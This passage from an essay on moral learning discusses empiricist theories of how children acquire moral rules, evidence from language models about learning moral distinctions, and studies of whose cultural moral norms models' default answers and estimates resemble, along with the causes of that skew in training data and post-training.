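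People's inferences therefore moved in the direction the theory predicts, but not necessarily by the right amount. Even with equal groups, the examples favor a rule for Glerks by 16 to 1, which should produce a strong preference unless people already expect rules to apply to everyone. Age is a bigger problem for the theory, because seven- and eight-year-olds responded to the proportions but five- and six-year-olds ignored them. Children distinguish moral rules from conventions years earlier, so if they do it by statistical inference, they must have the ability well before it shows up in this task, and the Dalmatian study suggests that they might.

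Nichols also offers an explanation of how people judge cases that no rule mentions. Mikhail and other moral grammarians argue that people rely on innate principles such as "whatever isn't forbidden is permitted." Nichols thinks people can instead infer what is allowed by assuming that whoever teaches them the rules is well informed and trying to help. A helpful teacher who lists only prohibitions presumably thinks everything else is permitted, and one who lists only permissions presumably thinks everything else is forbidden. People can reason the same way about nonmoral rules, such as those on parking signs.

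Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, tested this with a story about a farm where mice have a book of just two rules. The co-authors included both Mikhail, a moral grammarian, and his critic Nichols. Adults who read that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn rated a visit to the green barn 1.93 on a six-point scale of permissibility. Those who read that mice must not visit the red and yellow barns rated it 5.74. Among 103 children aged four to six, the kind of rule had no reliable effect overall, but older children who heard prohibitions were more likely than younger ones to say that the green barn was okay. Either learning or an innate ability that matures late could explain this change.

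The experiments use rules about things like ribbons and barns, which people don feel guilty about, and Fu argues that people may learn real moral norms in a different way. Fu also points out that people can work out a norm without adopting it. But the lack of moral content partly helps Nichols's argument. If people can infer the scope of a rule about barns, they have a general ability to infer the scope of rules, so a nativist can't assume that a rule about hitting requires a special moral ability. Children might still have such an ability and use it. Fu notes that Nichols sometimes claims only that people could learn moral distinctions statistically and sometimes that they actually do. The experiments support the first claim much better than the second.

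### Disagreement and reflection

Nichols also tries to explain why people treat some norms as binding on everyone and others as local. If children find that everyone around them condemns stealing but that people disagree about marrying cousins, they have some reason to treat the first norm as universal and the second as local. May illustrates this with an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month. She might assume this is true everywhere until people in movies call July a summer month. She can then conclude that each claim is true in its own hemisphere.

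This might help explain why people in Bhubaneswar told Shweder and his colleagues that no society could vote away rules about food and mourning. If a child never meets anyone who rejects these rules, she has no evidence that they are local. The theory predicts that people who grow up in mixed neighborhoods will treat such rules as more open to change, though they may also differ in other ways.

Moral learning includes asking what a rule is for, which *Learning social rules* (2016) distinguishes from learning the rule itself. Someone who thinks a rule exists to prevent suffering may decide that it should cover omissions too, even if nobody has ever applied it that way. May gives the example of Americans' attitudes toward gay people. These changed among people of many ages, ethnicities and religious denominations, so the change didn't come mainly from children learning new rules from their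 parents. He thinks many people found that they loved a gay relative or friend and couldn't consistently condemn other gay people. Such a change is still compatible with empiricism if the reasoning involved is domain-general.

### Where the candidate rules come from

The size principle chooses among rules that the learner has already thought of, and a nativist can argue that innate moral content is built into that set of candidates. In the example above, the five acts also fit a rule that forbids those five acts and nothing else. Its size is 5, so the evidence favors it over the narrow rule by (10/5)^5, which is again 32 to 1. A sensible child wouldn't conclude that this list is the rule, so the learner must start out thinking that arbitrary lists are unlikely to be rules.

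The learner also needs some concepts to begin with. To compare a rule against causing harm with one against allowing it, she needs to understand causes, agents and harm. She needs a concept of intention to learn the side-effect distinction, and some idea of a violation to learn any rule from violations. Nichols's theory assumes she already has these concepts. It also deals with fairly simple distinctions, whereas ordinary adults know, for example, that self-defense excuses some violence and provocation excuses it only partly.

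Most of what the theory assumes isn't specifically moral. A child needs concepts of cause and intention to predict what people will do, and a preference for simple hypotheses over arbitrary lists helps with learning words as well as rules. The idea of a violation is harder to account for. Prinz would derive it from emotions such as anger and guilt, while Sripada and Stich would assign it to an innate mechanism for norms. In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols suggests that people are built to follow rules in general. Lopez likewise thinks some of children's early social and normative capacities are plausibly innate but not specific to morality.

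Nichols and Lopez reject innate moral principles, but they don't claim that the mind starts out blank. If the mind's innate capacities turned out to work only for rules whose violation people resent, and not for the rules of games and table manners, those capacities would be much closer to Sripada and Stich's mechanism.

### Deep learning and moderate empiricism

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. Nobody gives it a list of candidate moral rules. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that the success of deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, supports a moderate form of empiricism. According to this view, the mind starts with general faculties, such as perception, memory, imagination and attention, and gets its concepts from experience.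 Buckner traces the view to philosophers such as John Locke, David Hume and William James.

A network can have a substantial learning bias without having built-in concepts. Convolutional networks, which are used to recognize images, apply the same small detectors to every part of a picture, then pool the results from neighboring places. This design assumes that an object remains the same kind of thing when it moves slightly. The assumption makes learning far more efficient, but it doesn't tell the network what a dog or a chair is. The networks behind current language models have another general bias, called attention, which lets them use any earlier part of a text to predict the next piece. Attention helps with sermons and computer code alike, and it contains no concept of harm or promising.

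The objection about candidate rules therefore still applies to networks, but in a different form. A network's design and training procedure make some patterns easier to learn than others, so it has something like a set of candidate rules with different starting probabilities. But the engineers who chose the design weren't thinking about morality, so if the network learns to distinguish causing harm from allowing it, it is implausible that the distinction was built into the design.

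A nativist about people could accept this and reply that general biases are enough only with an enormous amount of data. Buckner himself doesn't think present networks have every faculty his empiricists described. He draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher Sophie de Grouchy, who traced morality to a sympathy that begins with an infant's dependence on its caregivers, and a language model has nothing like that dependence.

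### What moral distinctions models have learned

Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and their colleagues released in 2021, was an early attempt to teach everyday morality to a language model. Its developers wanted it to recognize that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news isn't. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgments that draws on crowdworkers' ratings. Delphi agreed with human raters on most cases outside its training data. A general network can therefore extend moral verdicts to new situations, but no child gets over a million labeled verdicts. Delphi also started from a model already pretrained on web text.

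Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, asked how much base models know about morality without such lessons. They took moral claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" and had a program label each one true or false without using any human answers. The program begins with a few random labels and searches for a set that scores well on

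Σ log P(label | claim, all the other labeled claims) − penalty for contradictions

The first term is high when the base model can predict each label from the others. If the model has learned a consistent moral outlook from its training text, labels that match that outlook should score well.

On a sample of 2,024 items from the Norm Bank, the resulting labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models. The base model Llama-3.1-8B had done barely better than chance when asked directly. On everyday moral cases from the ETHICS collection, its accuracy rose from 65% to 86%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 67% to 96%. The method did worse on questions about which of two events is more pleasant, where the same two models reached only 60%. For the moral cases, then, the base models already contained much of the relevant information, but asking them directly had failed to bring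 it out.

"Unsupervised" here only means that the researchers supplied no moral labels at this stage, but the pretraining text is full of moral verdicts. It may include the test questions, since both collections were public before developers trained these models. Some of the ETHICS cases came from a Reddit forum where users vote on who behaved badly. The English speakers who wrote and checked most of the other ETHICS cases lived in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, so accuracy measures agreement with people like them.

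In a third test, models judged whether 213 kinds of people, from women to residents of particular countries, have each of 38 human rights. By the researchers' standard, base models were wrong 12% of the time, compared with 4% for the program's labels. All the models did better when "have the right" was changed to "should have the right." Some of the supposed errors may therefore have been answers about whether people have a right in practice, since poor people, for example, may lack a right they should have.

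Accuracy doesn't reveal how a model represents moral concerns internally. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined this in seven base models and their seven post-trained counterparts. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers gave the models short stories about violations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity (the theory's other name for purity). For each concern, they averaged the activations for its stories and subtracted the average for contrasting stories. For care, this gives

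**v** = mean(activations for care stories) − mean(activations for other stories)

They could then measure how far the activations for any new text pointed in the direction of **v**.

The directions also picked up differences among Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern. For example, posts labeled as being about care tended to score differently on the care direction from other posts. The pattern was already present in base models, and post-training changed parts of it. Adding a multiple of **v** to a model's activations while it was answering shifted its moral judgments in predictable ways, which shows that the directions affect the models' answers and don't just correlate with them.

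Yu and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion when they take this to support theories on which morality has several distinct concerns over theories on which it is all about harm. People wrote the stories to fit the foundations, and the same method could find a direction that separates recipes from football reports. Stories about loyalty mention teams and countries more often than stories about sanctity do, so a network could separate them by topic. The Reddit posts make topic less likely to be the whole explanation, but their labels used the same theory's categories.

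The finding does undercut one argument for innateness. If brain scans revealed separate patterns for care, loyalty and purity in adults, that would not by itself show that people are born with those foundations, because these networks had no innate foundations and still developed separable patterns from text alone.

### From models to children

Fu argues that language models can engage in moral cognition, and that this further refutes the idea that human moral cognition is domain-specific. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a general network's ability to learn a skill does not show that humans or animals acquire it the same way. For example, a dove that has never heard another dove still grows up to coo normally, yet an engineer could train a general network on recordings of doves until it cooed perfectly.

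The comparison also shows that the models do affect one argument for nativism, the claim that no general learner could acquire the ability in question. Biologists think cooing is innate because of how doves develop in isolation, and the network does not change that evidence. If their only reason had been that no general learner could master cooing, the network would have refuted their argument. Moral nativists have often relied on this second kind of argument, because raising children in isolation would be unethical.

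But they have usually claimed, more carefully, that general learning can't get moral distinctions out of the evidence children actually have. A child who hears ten million words a year will have heard 50 million by the age of five. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which appears in both 2026 studies, on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, which is more than 200,000 times as many words as the child hears. The model may have needed only a small part of this text to learn these distinctions, but we can't tell how much from its final performance.

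Models and children also learn from different content. People explain their verdicts at length in advice columns, court judgments and religious commentaries. Philosophers have published the principle about means and side effects, along with hundreds of discussions of trolley cases. A model that judges these cases as most people do may have learned from text that states the answer, while the nativist's puzzle is how children learn principles that nobody around them can state. Children, however, see angry and hurt faces, and they can do something, watch the reaction and try again. A language model has none of these advantages in pretraining.

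The hardest problem is still that people wrote the text a model learns from, so the model may be picking up patterns that come from the writers' innate moral structure, if they have any. A model's success is therefore about as likely if nativism is true as if it is false, and by itself is little evidence for either. But children also learn from adults whose moral psychology is already in place. If adults' behavior shows innate distinctions clearly enough for a general learner to pick up, children may be able to learn those distinctions without being born with them. A nativist would then have to explain what innate structure adds for a child who grows up among other people.

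General learning can extract many moral distinctions from what people produce, so nativists can't treat such learning as impossible in principle. They need to show that the evidence available to a child is too limited, or rely on other evidence, such as moral norms that children find unusually hard to learn. May points out that if AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions that children face, this would count against Nichols.

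Testing either inference would require much smaller models and more suitable text. Researchers in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, already train models on 100 million words or fewer, though they have mostly tested them on grammar and general language understanding. A moral version could use transcripts of adults talking to children. Researchers could remove complaints about omissions from the transcripts, or add more, and see whether the model's rules become narrower or wider as Nichols's theory predicts.

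Such transcripts would still reflect the parents' moral psychology. To avoid this, researchers could invent a community that blames bystanders more than thieves, and measure how many examples a model and children each need to learn its norms. If the model learned them from as few examples as ordinary norms but the children needed many more, the children might have a bias that didn't come from the evidence. The children would again have to be too young to have learned which rules to expect.

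## Whose moral judgments language models resemble

To find out whose moral norms a language model picks up from the text it learns from, researchers compare its answers with surveys. Some studies record the model's default answers, with no society named in the prompt. Others ask for society-conditioned estimates, meaning estimates of how people in a named society would judge. Both kinds of result have led people to call models WEIRD, but neither implies the other.

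### Early comparisons of default answers

In 2023, researchers and companies often claimed that language models performed at a "human" level. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) objected that such claims mean nothing unless they specify which people, because people around the world differ so much. They asked OpenAI's GPT the questions in the World Values Survey, collected 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The cleaned data had 262 variables.

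For each nation, they correlated GPT's average answers with those of the nation's people across all these variables. They then compared these correlations with an existing measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States. The more a nation's culture differed from American culture, the less its people tended to answer like GPT, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations that had a distance score. A separate analysis grouped GPT most closely with the United States and Uruguay, and placed it farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

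Resemblance to GPT correlated even more strongly with national income per person and with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy (0.85 for both). Many of the richest countries are Western, so the analysis can't show whether GPT resembled Westerners in particular or people in rich countries generally. Although GPT was nearest to WEIRD populations, it wasn't very close to any population. When the researchers condensed the answers into a few main dimensions, GPT was an outlier on the third and fourth.

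Much of the World Values Survey concerns trust, happiness, politics and the economy rather than right and wrong. Atari and colleagues' other two tasks weren't about morality either. In one, GPT had to say which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and a beard, go together. People in WEIRD societies are more likely to pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

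In the other task, GPT listed ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal characteristics, as WEIRD people do, rather than family ties and social roles. This was an estimate of other people's answers rather than a default answer, and it was poor because most people in the world aren't WEIRD.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024). According to the summary in *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025), the models leaned toward the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. But a model can be placed near Sweden on that map because of its answers about God or trust rather than its moral judgments. Tao and colleagues also named countries in their prompts and found that the models were less accurate for poorer and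 non-English-speaking populations.

These studies showed that the default answers of some early models were closer to those of WEIRD populations than to those of most others. OpenAI has since replaced those models, and neither study focused on moral judgments.

### Estimates of moral values in named countries

Mohammadi and colleagues prompted 20 models to recall a country's norms, reason about whether a behavior was acceptable there, and give a score from −1 to 1. They compared these scores with World Values Survey answers on 19 moral topics in 55 countries. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, reached a correlation of 0.90, and GPT-4o reached 0.89.

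These figures make the models look like excellent guides to moral differences between countries, but the correlation covers all 1,045 combinations of country and topic. A model gets credit for knowing that people nearly everywhere condemn some acts more than others. Suppose that differences between topics account for a share *s* of the variance in the survey scores, and that a model gives every country the world average for each topic. Its scores will then correlate with the survey at

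*r* = √*s*

If *s* were 0.64, a model that knew nothing about any individual country would reach a correlation of 0.8.

The models' average correlation was 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 in the rest of the world. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) also reports better results for WEIRD nations. Many of the earlier or smaller models in that study had near-zero or negative correlations, while advanced models trained to follow instructions did much better.

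*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari (the first author of *Which Humans?*), examined the same problem. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the MFQ-2, the questionnaire on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and compared the estimates with the answers of about 90,800 people.

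The models tended to overestimate how much people value care and underestimate how much they value purity. They also overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

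Differences in how people use rating scales could explain part of this. If Nigerians agree more readily than Canadians with statements of any kind, they will score higher on all six concerns, and a model that doesn't account for this will seem to underestimate their morality. But a general habit of agreeing can't by itself explain why the size and direction of the errors differed from one concern to another.

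The pattern also held in other checks. Dolan describes a second survey of 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in which the researchers questioned both the people and the models in local languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. They did so again with a different questionnaire, answered by people in 63 countries, that covered the seven kinds of cooperation Curry and colleagues studied.

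The people in the main survey answered online, so they may be better educated and more in touch with the rest of the world than others in their countries. The models were also old by the time the study came out. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the newest of the three, in May 2024. The researchers also tested some of Meta's and Google's models, but the study can't show whether models from 2025 and 2026 make the same errors.

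### Everyday norms in ninety societies

In September 2026, Eriksson and colleagues reported tests of newer models, based on the survey in which people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios. They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the name of a society and a scenario, such as arguing at a party, and asked for the average rating that people there would give. They asked five times for each combination and averaged the answers.

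Estimates can go wrong in two independent ways. A model might know that Swedes accept a behavior more than Algerians do, but greatly underestimate the gap. Or it might get the size of the differences between societies about right, but be wrong about which societies are strict and which are lenient. Eriksson and colleagues measured the first kind of error as compression. For each scenario,

compression = SD of the model's estimates across societies / SD of the survey averages across societies

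where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A value of 1 would mean that the model's estimates varied as much as the survey averages. To measure the second kind of error, they calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies, again separately for each scenario. They then averaged both figures over the 150 scenarios.

| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation corrected for noise | Average error (scale points) |
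|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

In all four models' ratings, societies therefore differed less than half as much as they did in the survey. Random error in the survey accounts for a little of this, because small samples make societies' averages look more spread out than they are. Correcting for it raised the ratios to between 0.47 and 0.54. Within each society, the models spread their ratings of different scenarios more widely than people did, so the small differences between societies weren't just due to the models avoiding the ends of the scale. For example, they rated laughing at a party very differently from laughing at a funeral, but their ratings of laughing at a funeral varied little between societies.

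The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter. Depending on the model, the correlation between predictions and survey results was below 0.30 for 49% to 66% of scenarios. Sampling error in the survey would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.90, but the models were far below that.

The two errors compound each other. If one society's average rating for a scenario is a point above the world average, a model's estimate for that society should be a point above the model's own average. The expected rise is the correlation multiplied by the compression ratio. For a scenario with GPT-5's average figures, this is

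0.27 × 0.49 ≈ 0.13

or about an eighth of a point.

These correlations look much worse than the 0.90 that Mohammadi and colleagues reported for an older model, probably mainly because Eriksson and colleagues compared societies one scenario at a time. A model therefore got no credit for predicting that some behaviors are more acceptable than others everywhere. The studies also covered different subjects. Journalists, clergy and politicians argue in print about divorce and homosexuality, but few people write about whether Peruvians object to people reading newspapers on a bus.

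The survey's samples were mostly students and weren't nationally representative. However, on three values that representative surveys also measure, including belief in God, the two sources' national averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85. Asking GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students instead of people in general hardly improved its correlation with the students' actual ratings. Compression also remained when the researchers reworded the question or used a scale from 0 to 100. They first found compression with GPT-5, then registered a prediction that it would recur before testing the three later models.

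Eriksson's group hasn't asked people to estimate norms in 90 societies, so there is no human baseline for this task. In earlier research, the group found that language models estimated everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most human participants did. A typical Swede might do no better than GPT-5 at estimating what is acceptable in Algeria. The results show that the models estimate foreign norms unreliably, but they don't show that people would do better.

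### Why kissing is easier than talking

The models did much better on some behaviors than on others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models ranked the 15 behaviors in much the same order.

These behaviors tended to be ones that respondents considered vulgar when they saw a problem with them. Differences between societies don't fully explain this pattern, because the correlation between a scenario's vulgarity and the models' accuracy was between 0.48 and 0.54 after controlling for how much societies' ratings varied. How inconsiderate people found a scenario was a much worse predictor. Eriksson and colleagues had registered the prediction about vulgarity in advance too, but with only 15 behaviors, a few unusual ones could have a large influence on the result.

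They suggest that people may write more openly about how cultures differ in judging vulgar behavior. Travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public in some countries but seldom mention talking. If this is right, models learn best about the differences that people find worth writing down, and may learn least about the norms that locals take for granted, which anthropologists also sometimes miss.

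The researchers also mention a possible connection with purity, since concern about vulgarity is linked to it. This could be consistent with the finding that GPT models underestimated purity in most countries, because a model could correctly rank two countries by how much their people care about purity while underestimating both. The two studies also used different models and questions.

### Rich societies and local languages

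The models made smaller errors for more developed societies. Before measuring this, Eriksson and colleagues subtracted each society's average error across the 150 scenarios, so that a model wouldn't count as inaccurate just for rating everything there a little too strictly. The remaining errors had correlations with the Human Development Index of between −0.52 and −0.77, depending on the model.

Two features of the survey ratings could help explain why the models' estimates fit richer societies better, apart from any greater knowledge of those societies. Richer societies tended to have norms closer to those of other societies, so a guess based on the average society would fit them better. People in richer societies also spread their ratings more widely across scenarios. The models spread their ratings widely too, whichever society they were estimating, so their answers would tend to fit richer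 societies better.

The researchers then estimated the effects of development and these two features together. The association between development and error fell from −0.75 to −0.14 in standardized units for GPT-5, and from −0.77 to −0.17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, no reliable association remained. Someone who asks about norms in a poor country is still likely to get a worse answer, but this may not be because the model has less information about that country.

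The adjustment could also remove too much. Development and the spread of people's ratings correlate at 0.71 across societies, so their effects are hard to separate. If people in richer societies really draw sharper distinctions between good and bad behavior, a model that reproduces those distinctions reflects their judgments accurately.

Prompts in local languages helped a little. In 16 societies, using the survey's own translations reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.11 scale points and raised the correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12. The translations also increased the spread of the estimates, closing 22% to 69% of the gap between the models' compression ratios and 1.

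However, answers that vary more aren't always more accurate. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages, the extra differences matched the survey better for two of the models but not the other two. Language is also little help in telling apart two societies that share it. None of the models reproduced the surveyed differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

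### Defaults and the models' estimates of America

To study the models' defaults, Eriksson and colleagues also asked each model to rate the 150 scenarios with no society specified. They then compared these ratings with the same model's estimates for each of the 90 societies.

For three of the four models, the default ratings were closest to the model's estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States came second. The average distance was between 0.11 and 0.20 points on a scale with a five-point range. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest. The United States was not typical in the models' estimates, so typicality doesn't explain its closeness to the default ratings. When the researchers ranked 90 societies by how close a model's estimates for each were to the average of its estimates for the others, the United States came between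 40th and 81st.

The defaults were not especially close to Americans' actual ratings. In a ranking of the societies by how close their people's ratings were to a model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. A model can therefore answer as though the question were about America and still misstate what people there think.

One reason may be that the models were too strict. On average, their estimates of how acceptable behavior is were lower than people's own ratings, by 0.19 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and up to 0.64 for GPT-5.4. If the defaults were also too strict, they would be closer to the judgments of societies where people disapprove of more things, even if the models ranked behaviors from better to worse just as Americans do.

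The claim that models are WEIRD can therefore mean different things, including that their default answers resemble the survey answers of people in WEIRD countries. Atari and colleagues found this for an early GPT model across a broad range of values. The evidence is weaker for everyday norms in recent models. The United States was closer to the models' defaults than at least 66 of the 90 societies, but several other societies were closer than the United States in every model. One country's rank also can't show whether the defaults resemble the answers of WEIRD populations as a group.

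The statement may also mean that a model's default resembles its own estimates for WEIRD countries. The newer evidence for this is much stronger, at least for English-speaking countries. But this evidence only compares the model's answers with each other. To show that the model shares Americans' norms, researchers would also have to show that its estimates for America are accurate.

People sometimes use the phrase for a third claim, that models predict the moral judgments of WEIRD populations more accurately than those of other populations. A model whose own judgments were closest to Egyptians' could still predict Americans' judgments best if its training text described Americans in more detail. Studies that ask models to estimate a population's answers mostly support the claim, but the adjusted results for everyday norms don't establish why accuracy differs.

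Because compression makes a model's estimates for different societies so similar, its default is fairly close to all of them. A model's default was on average 0.19 to 0.30 points from the mean of its 90 sets of estimates, while the estimates missed people's actual ratings by an average of 0.68 to 0.93 points. The default was nearest to the estimates for the United States, but the margin was small compared with the models' errors about real people.

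This may help explain why, in Wedgwood and colleagues' tests, naming a country brought GPT-5.4's answers only slightly closer to those of people there. If a model predicts similar answers from people everywhere, naming a country can't change its answers much.

### Advice on personal dilemmas

Most people who ask a chatbot about a moral problem want advice, which differs from both a default rating and an estimate of what others think. An adviser might know that most people in a user's country disapprove of divorce and still recommend it. Jeripity Venkata audited such advice in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (April 2026).

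He wrote ten dilemmas in which someone asks what to do. In one, a woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career after marriage. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad but aging parents at home. He gave the dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash while posing as users from ten countries, sometimes by writing in the local language and sometimes by adding a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models then scored all 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

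Jeripity Venkata converted answers from the World Values Survey to the scale used to score the advice. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. The gap was largest for the dilemmas about a wife's career and an arranged marriage. For a dilemma about challenging a manager's decision, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey answers.

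Japan was the only country with a negative average gap, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the models relying on an outdated stereotype of Japan as a hierarchical, group-oriented society, when its people now give quite individualist answers in surveys. If so, the models can misjudge non-Western countries by exaggerating how different they are, as well as by treating everyone like an American.

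However, the survey scores behind these gaps are questionable. Mohammadi and colleagues list the World Values Survey's questions on whether acts are justifiable as questions 177 to 195, but the audit measures attitudes to divorce with question 45. The audit also gives Japan the highest possible score, 5.00, on both divorce and religion. Jeripity Venkata says that scores of 1.00 and 5.00 mean a country's average is at the end of the survey scale, but that would require every respondent to have given the same extreme answer.

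No advice can score above 5, so in the four dilemmas that use these two measures, the gap for Japan can only be zero or negative. Leaving out the two marriage dilemmas and the one about a wife's career made Japan's average gap slightly larger, at −0.48, but that average still included the two dilemmas that use the religion measure. Nigeria's divorce score is 1.00, so its gap in the marriage dilemmas can only be zero or positive. The method therefore partly determines the direction of the gaps in both countries.

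The scores for the advice itself don't depend on the survey. When users wrote in English and named their country, the average score was 3.05 for India, 3.50 for Japan, 3.78 for Nigeria and 4.40 for Germany. The American comparison, in which the prompt named no country, averaged 4.23. The models adapted their advice to the user's country, and their advice to Japanese users was less individualist than their advice to Nigerians. That order is hard to explain with the survey data, so it gives some support to the idea of a stereotype about Japan.

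People need to check even these scores. The two scoring models agreed only moderately (correlation 0.575), and the prompt included the user's country, so the models' own assumptions about that country could have affected the scores. Jeripity Venkata recommends having native speakers from each country rate a sample of the advice. These raters could also say whether they would want an adviser to follow local opinion, since comparing the advice with survey averages relies on the assumption that they would.

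## Rival explanations of the skew and what each predicts

There are four main explanations for why a model's default answers lean toward WEIRD populations. The text that models learn from may come mostly from a few societies, or companies may add those societies' values in post-training. The questionnaires may make models look Western when they have no settled moral outlook. Or a model, like anything that learns from examples, may take on the morality of whoever supplied the examples. All four could be partly true, but each implies that something different would have to change for the lean to disappear.

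### A few societies write most of the text

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of billions of web pages. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, report that English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages in its July 2026 crawl, compared with 1.3% for Turkish, 0.7% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic. English has a larger share of whole websites, 49.5% in August 2026 according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that only about 18.5% of the world's people speak English, while 4.1% speak Arabic.

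Companies then choose which text to train on, and their choices have often favored English further. The pretraining text for Llama 2, a 2023 model, was 89.7% English, according to Meta's figures as reproduced in *MEXA* (2024). Few companies disclose such figures, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates them by having base models write 100,000 random texts each and counting how many are in each language. For two sizes of Llama 2, the estimates ranked languages in roughly the disclosed order, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80.

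| Language | Share of people who speak it | Share of Common Crawl pages | Llama 2 (disclosed) | Qwen 3 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5% | 42.1% | 89.7% | 73.4% |
| Chinese | 14.3% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 22.8% |
| Spanish | 6.8% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| German | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Japanese | 1.5% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

German and Japanese each account for a larger share of web pages than of the world's speakers, so the web overrepresents rich societies in general, not just English-speaking ones. When developers select training text, they remove most of that advantage for every language except English and, in some Chinese models, Chinese. Even Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, seems to have been trained on about three times as much English as Chinese.

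Developers don't have to select text this way. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Swiss public institutions trained on 15 trillion words and word fragments in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. But developers who want high scores on English or Chinese tests have a reason to leave other languages out. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on a very large model, warns that lower-quality text in other languages, especially Arabic or Japanese, can considerably harm performance on those tests. Multilingual text made up 4% of that model's training data.

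The web's own imbalance has historical causes. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) points out that the internet began in the English-speaking world and was popular there for longer. Common Crawl's computers are also in the United States, which may lead some multilingual websites to send them the English version of a page. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* notes that people outside WEIRD countries are less likely to be able to read and write, use the internet, or publish where AI companies can easily collect their work.

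The kind of text matters too. Jeripity Venkata suggests that written advice in English, such as self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts, is particularly individualist. If so, a model could be trained on plenty of Indian news and fiction and still learn mostly from Americans how to give advice.

A text's language is only a rough guide to its writer's society, though. Indians and Nigerians write a great deal of English, and an Egyptian and a Moroccan who both write in Arabic may disagree. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to assign 30.9 billion web documents to countries by their web addresses, but found no usable sign of a country for 74% of them. Of the documents they could assign, 1.33 billion were in British English and 546 were in Chichewa from Malawi. The corpus explanation therefore has good evidence that text is unevenly distributed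 across languages and countries, but nobody knows what share of it comes from people with WEIRD moral views.

### Companies add the values afterward

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) argue in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* that if the people who rate replies in post-training are mostly from WEIRD populations, the training will systematically favor those raters' assumptions. Jeripity Venkata adds that users may reinforce the effect. If users from individualist cultures rate advice about personal autonomy higher, and the company trains on those ratings, the next model will give more of that advice.

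The people whose feedback is available do seem to be unrepresentative. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a public collection of chats with language models. English made up 76.3% of them, but only an estimated 25.9% of internet users use it. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. Ratings that companies collect privately might be more varied.

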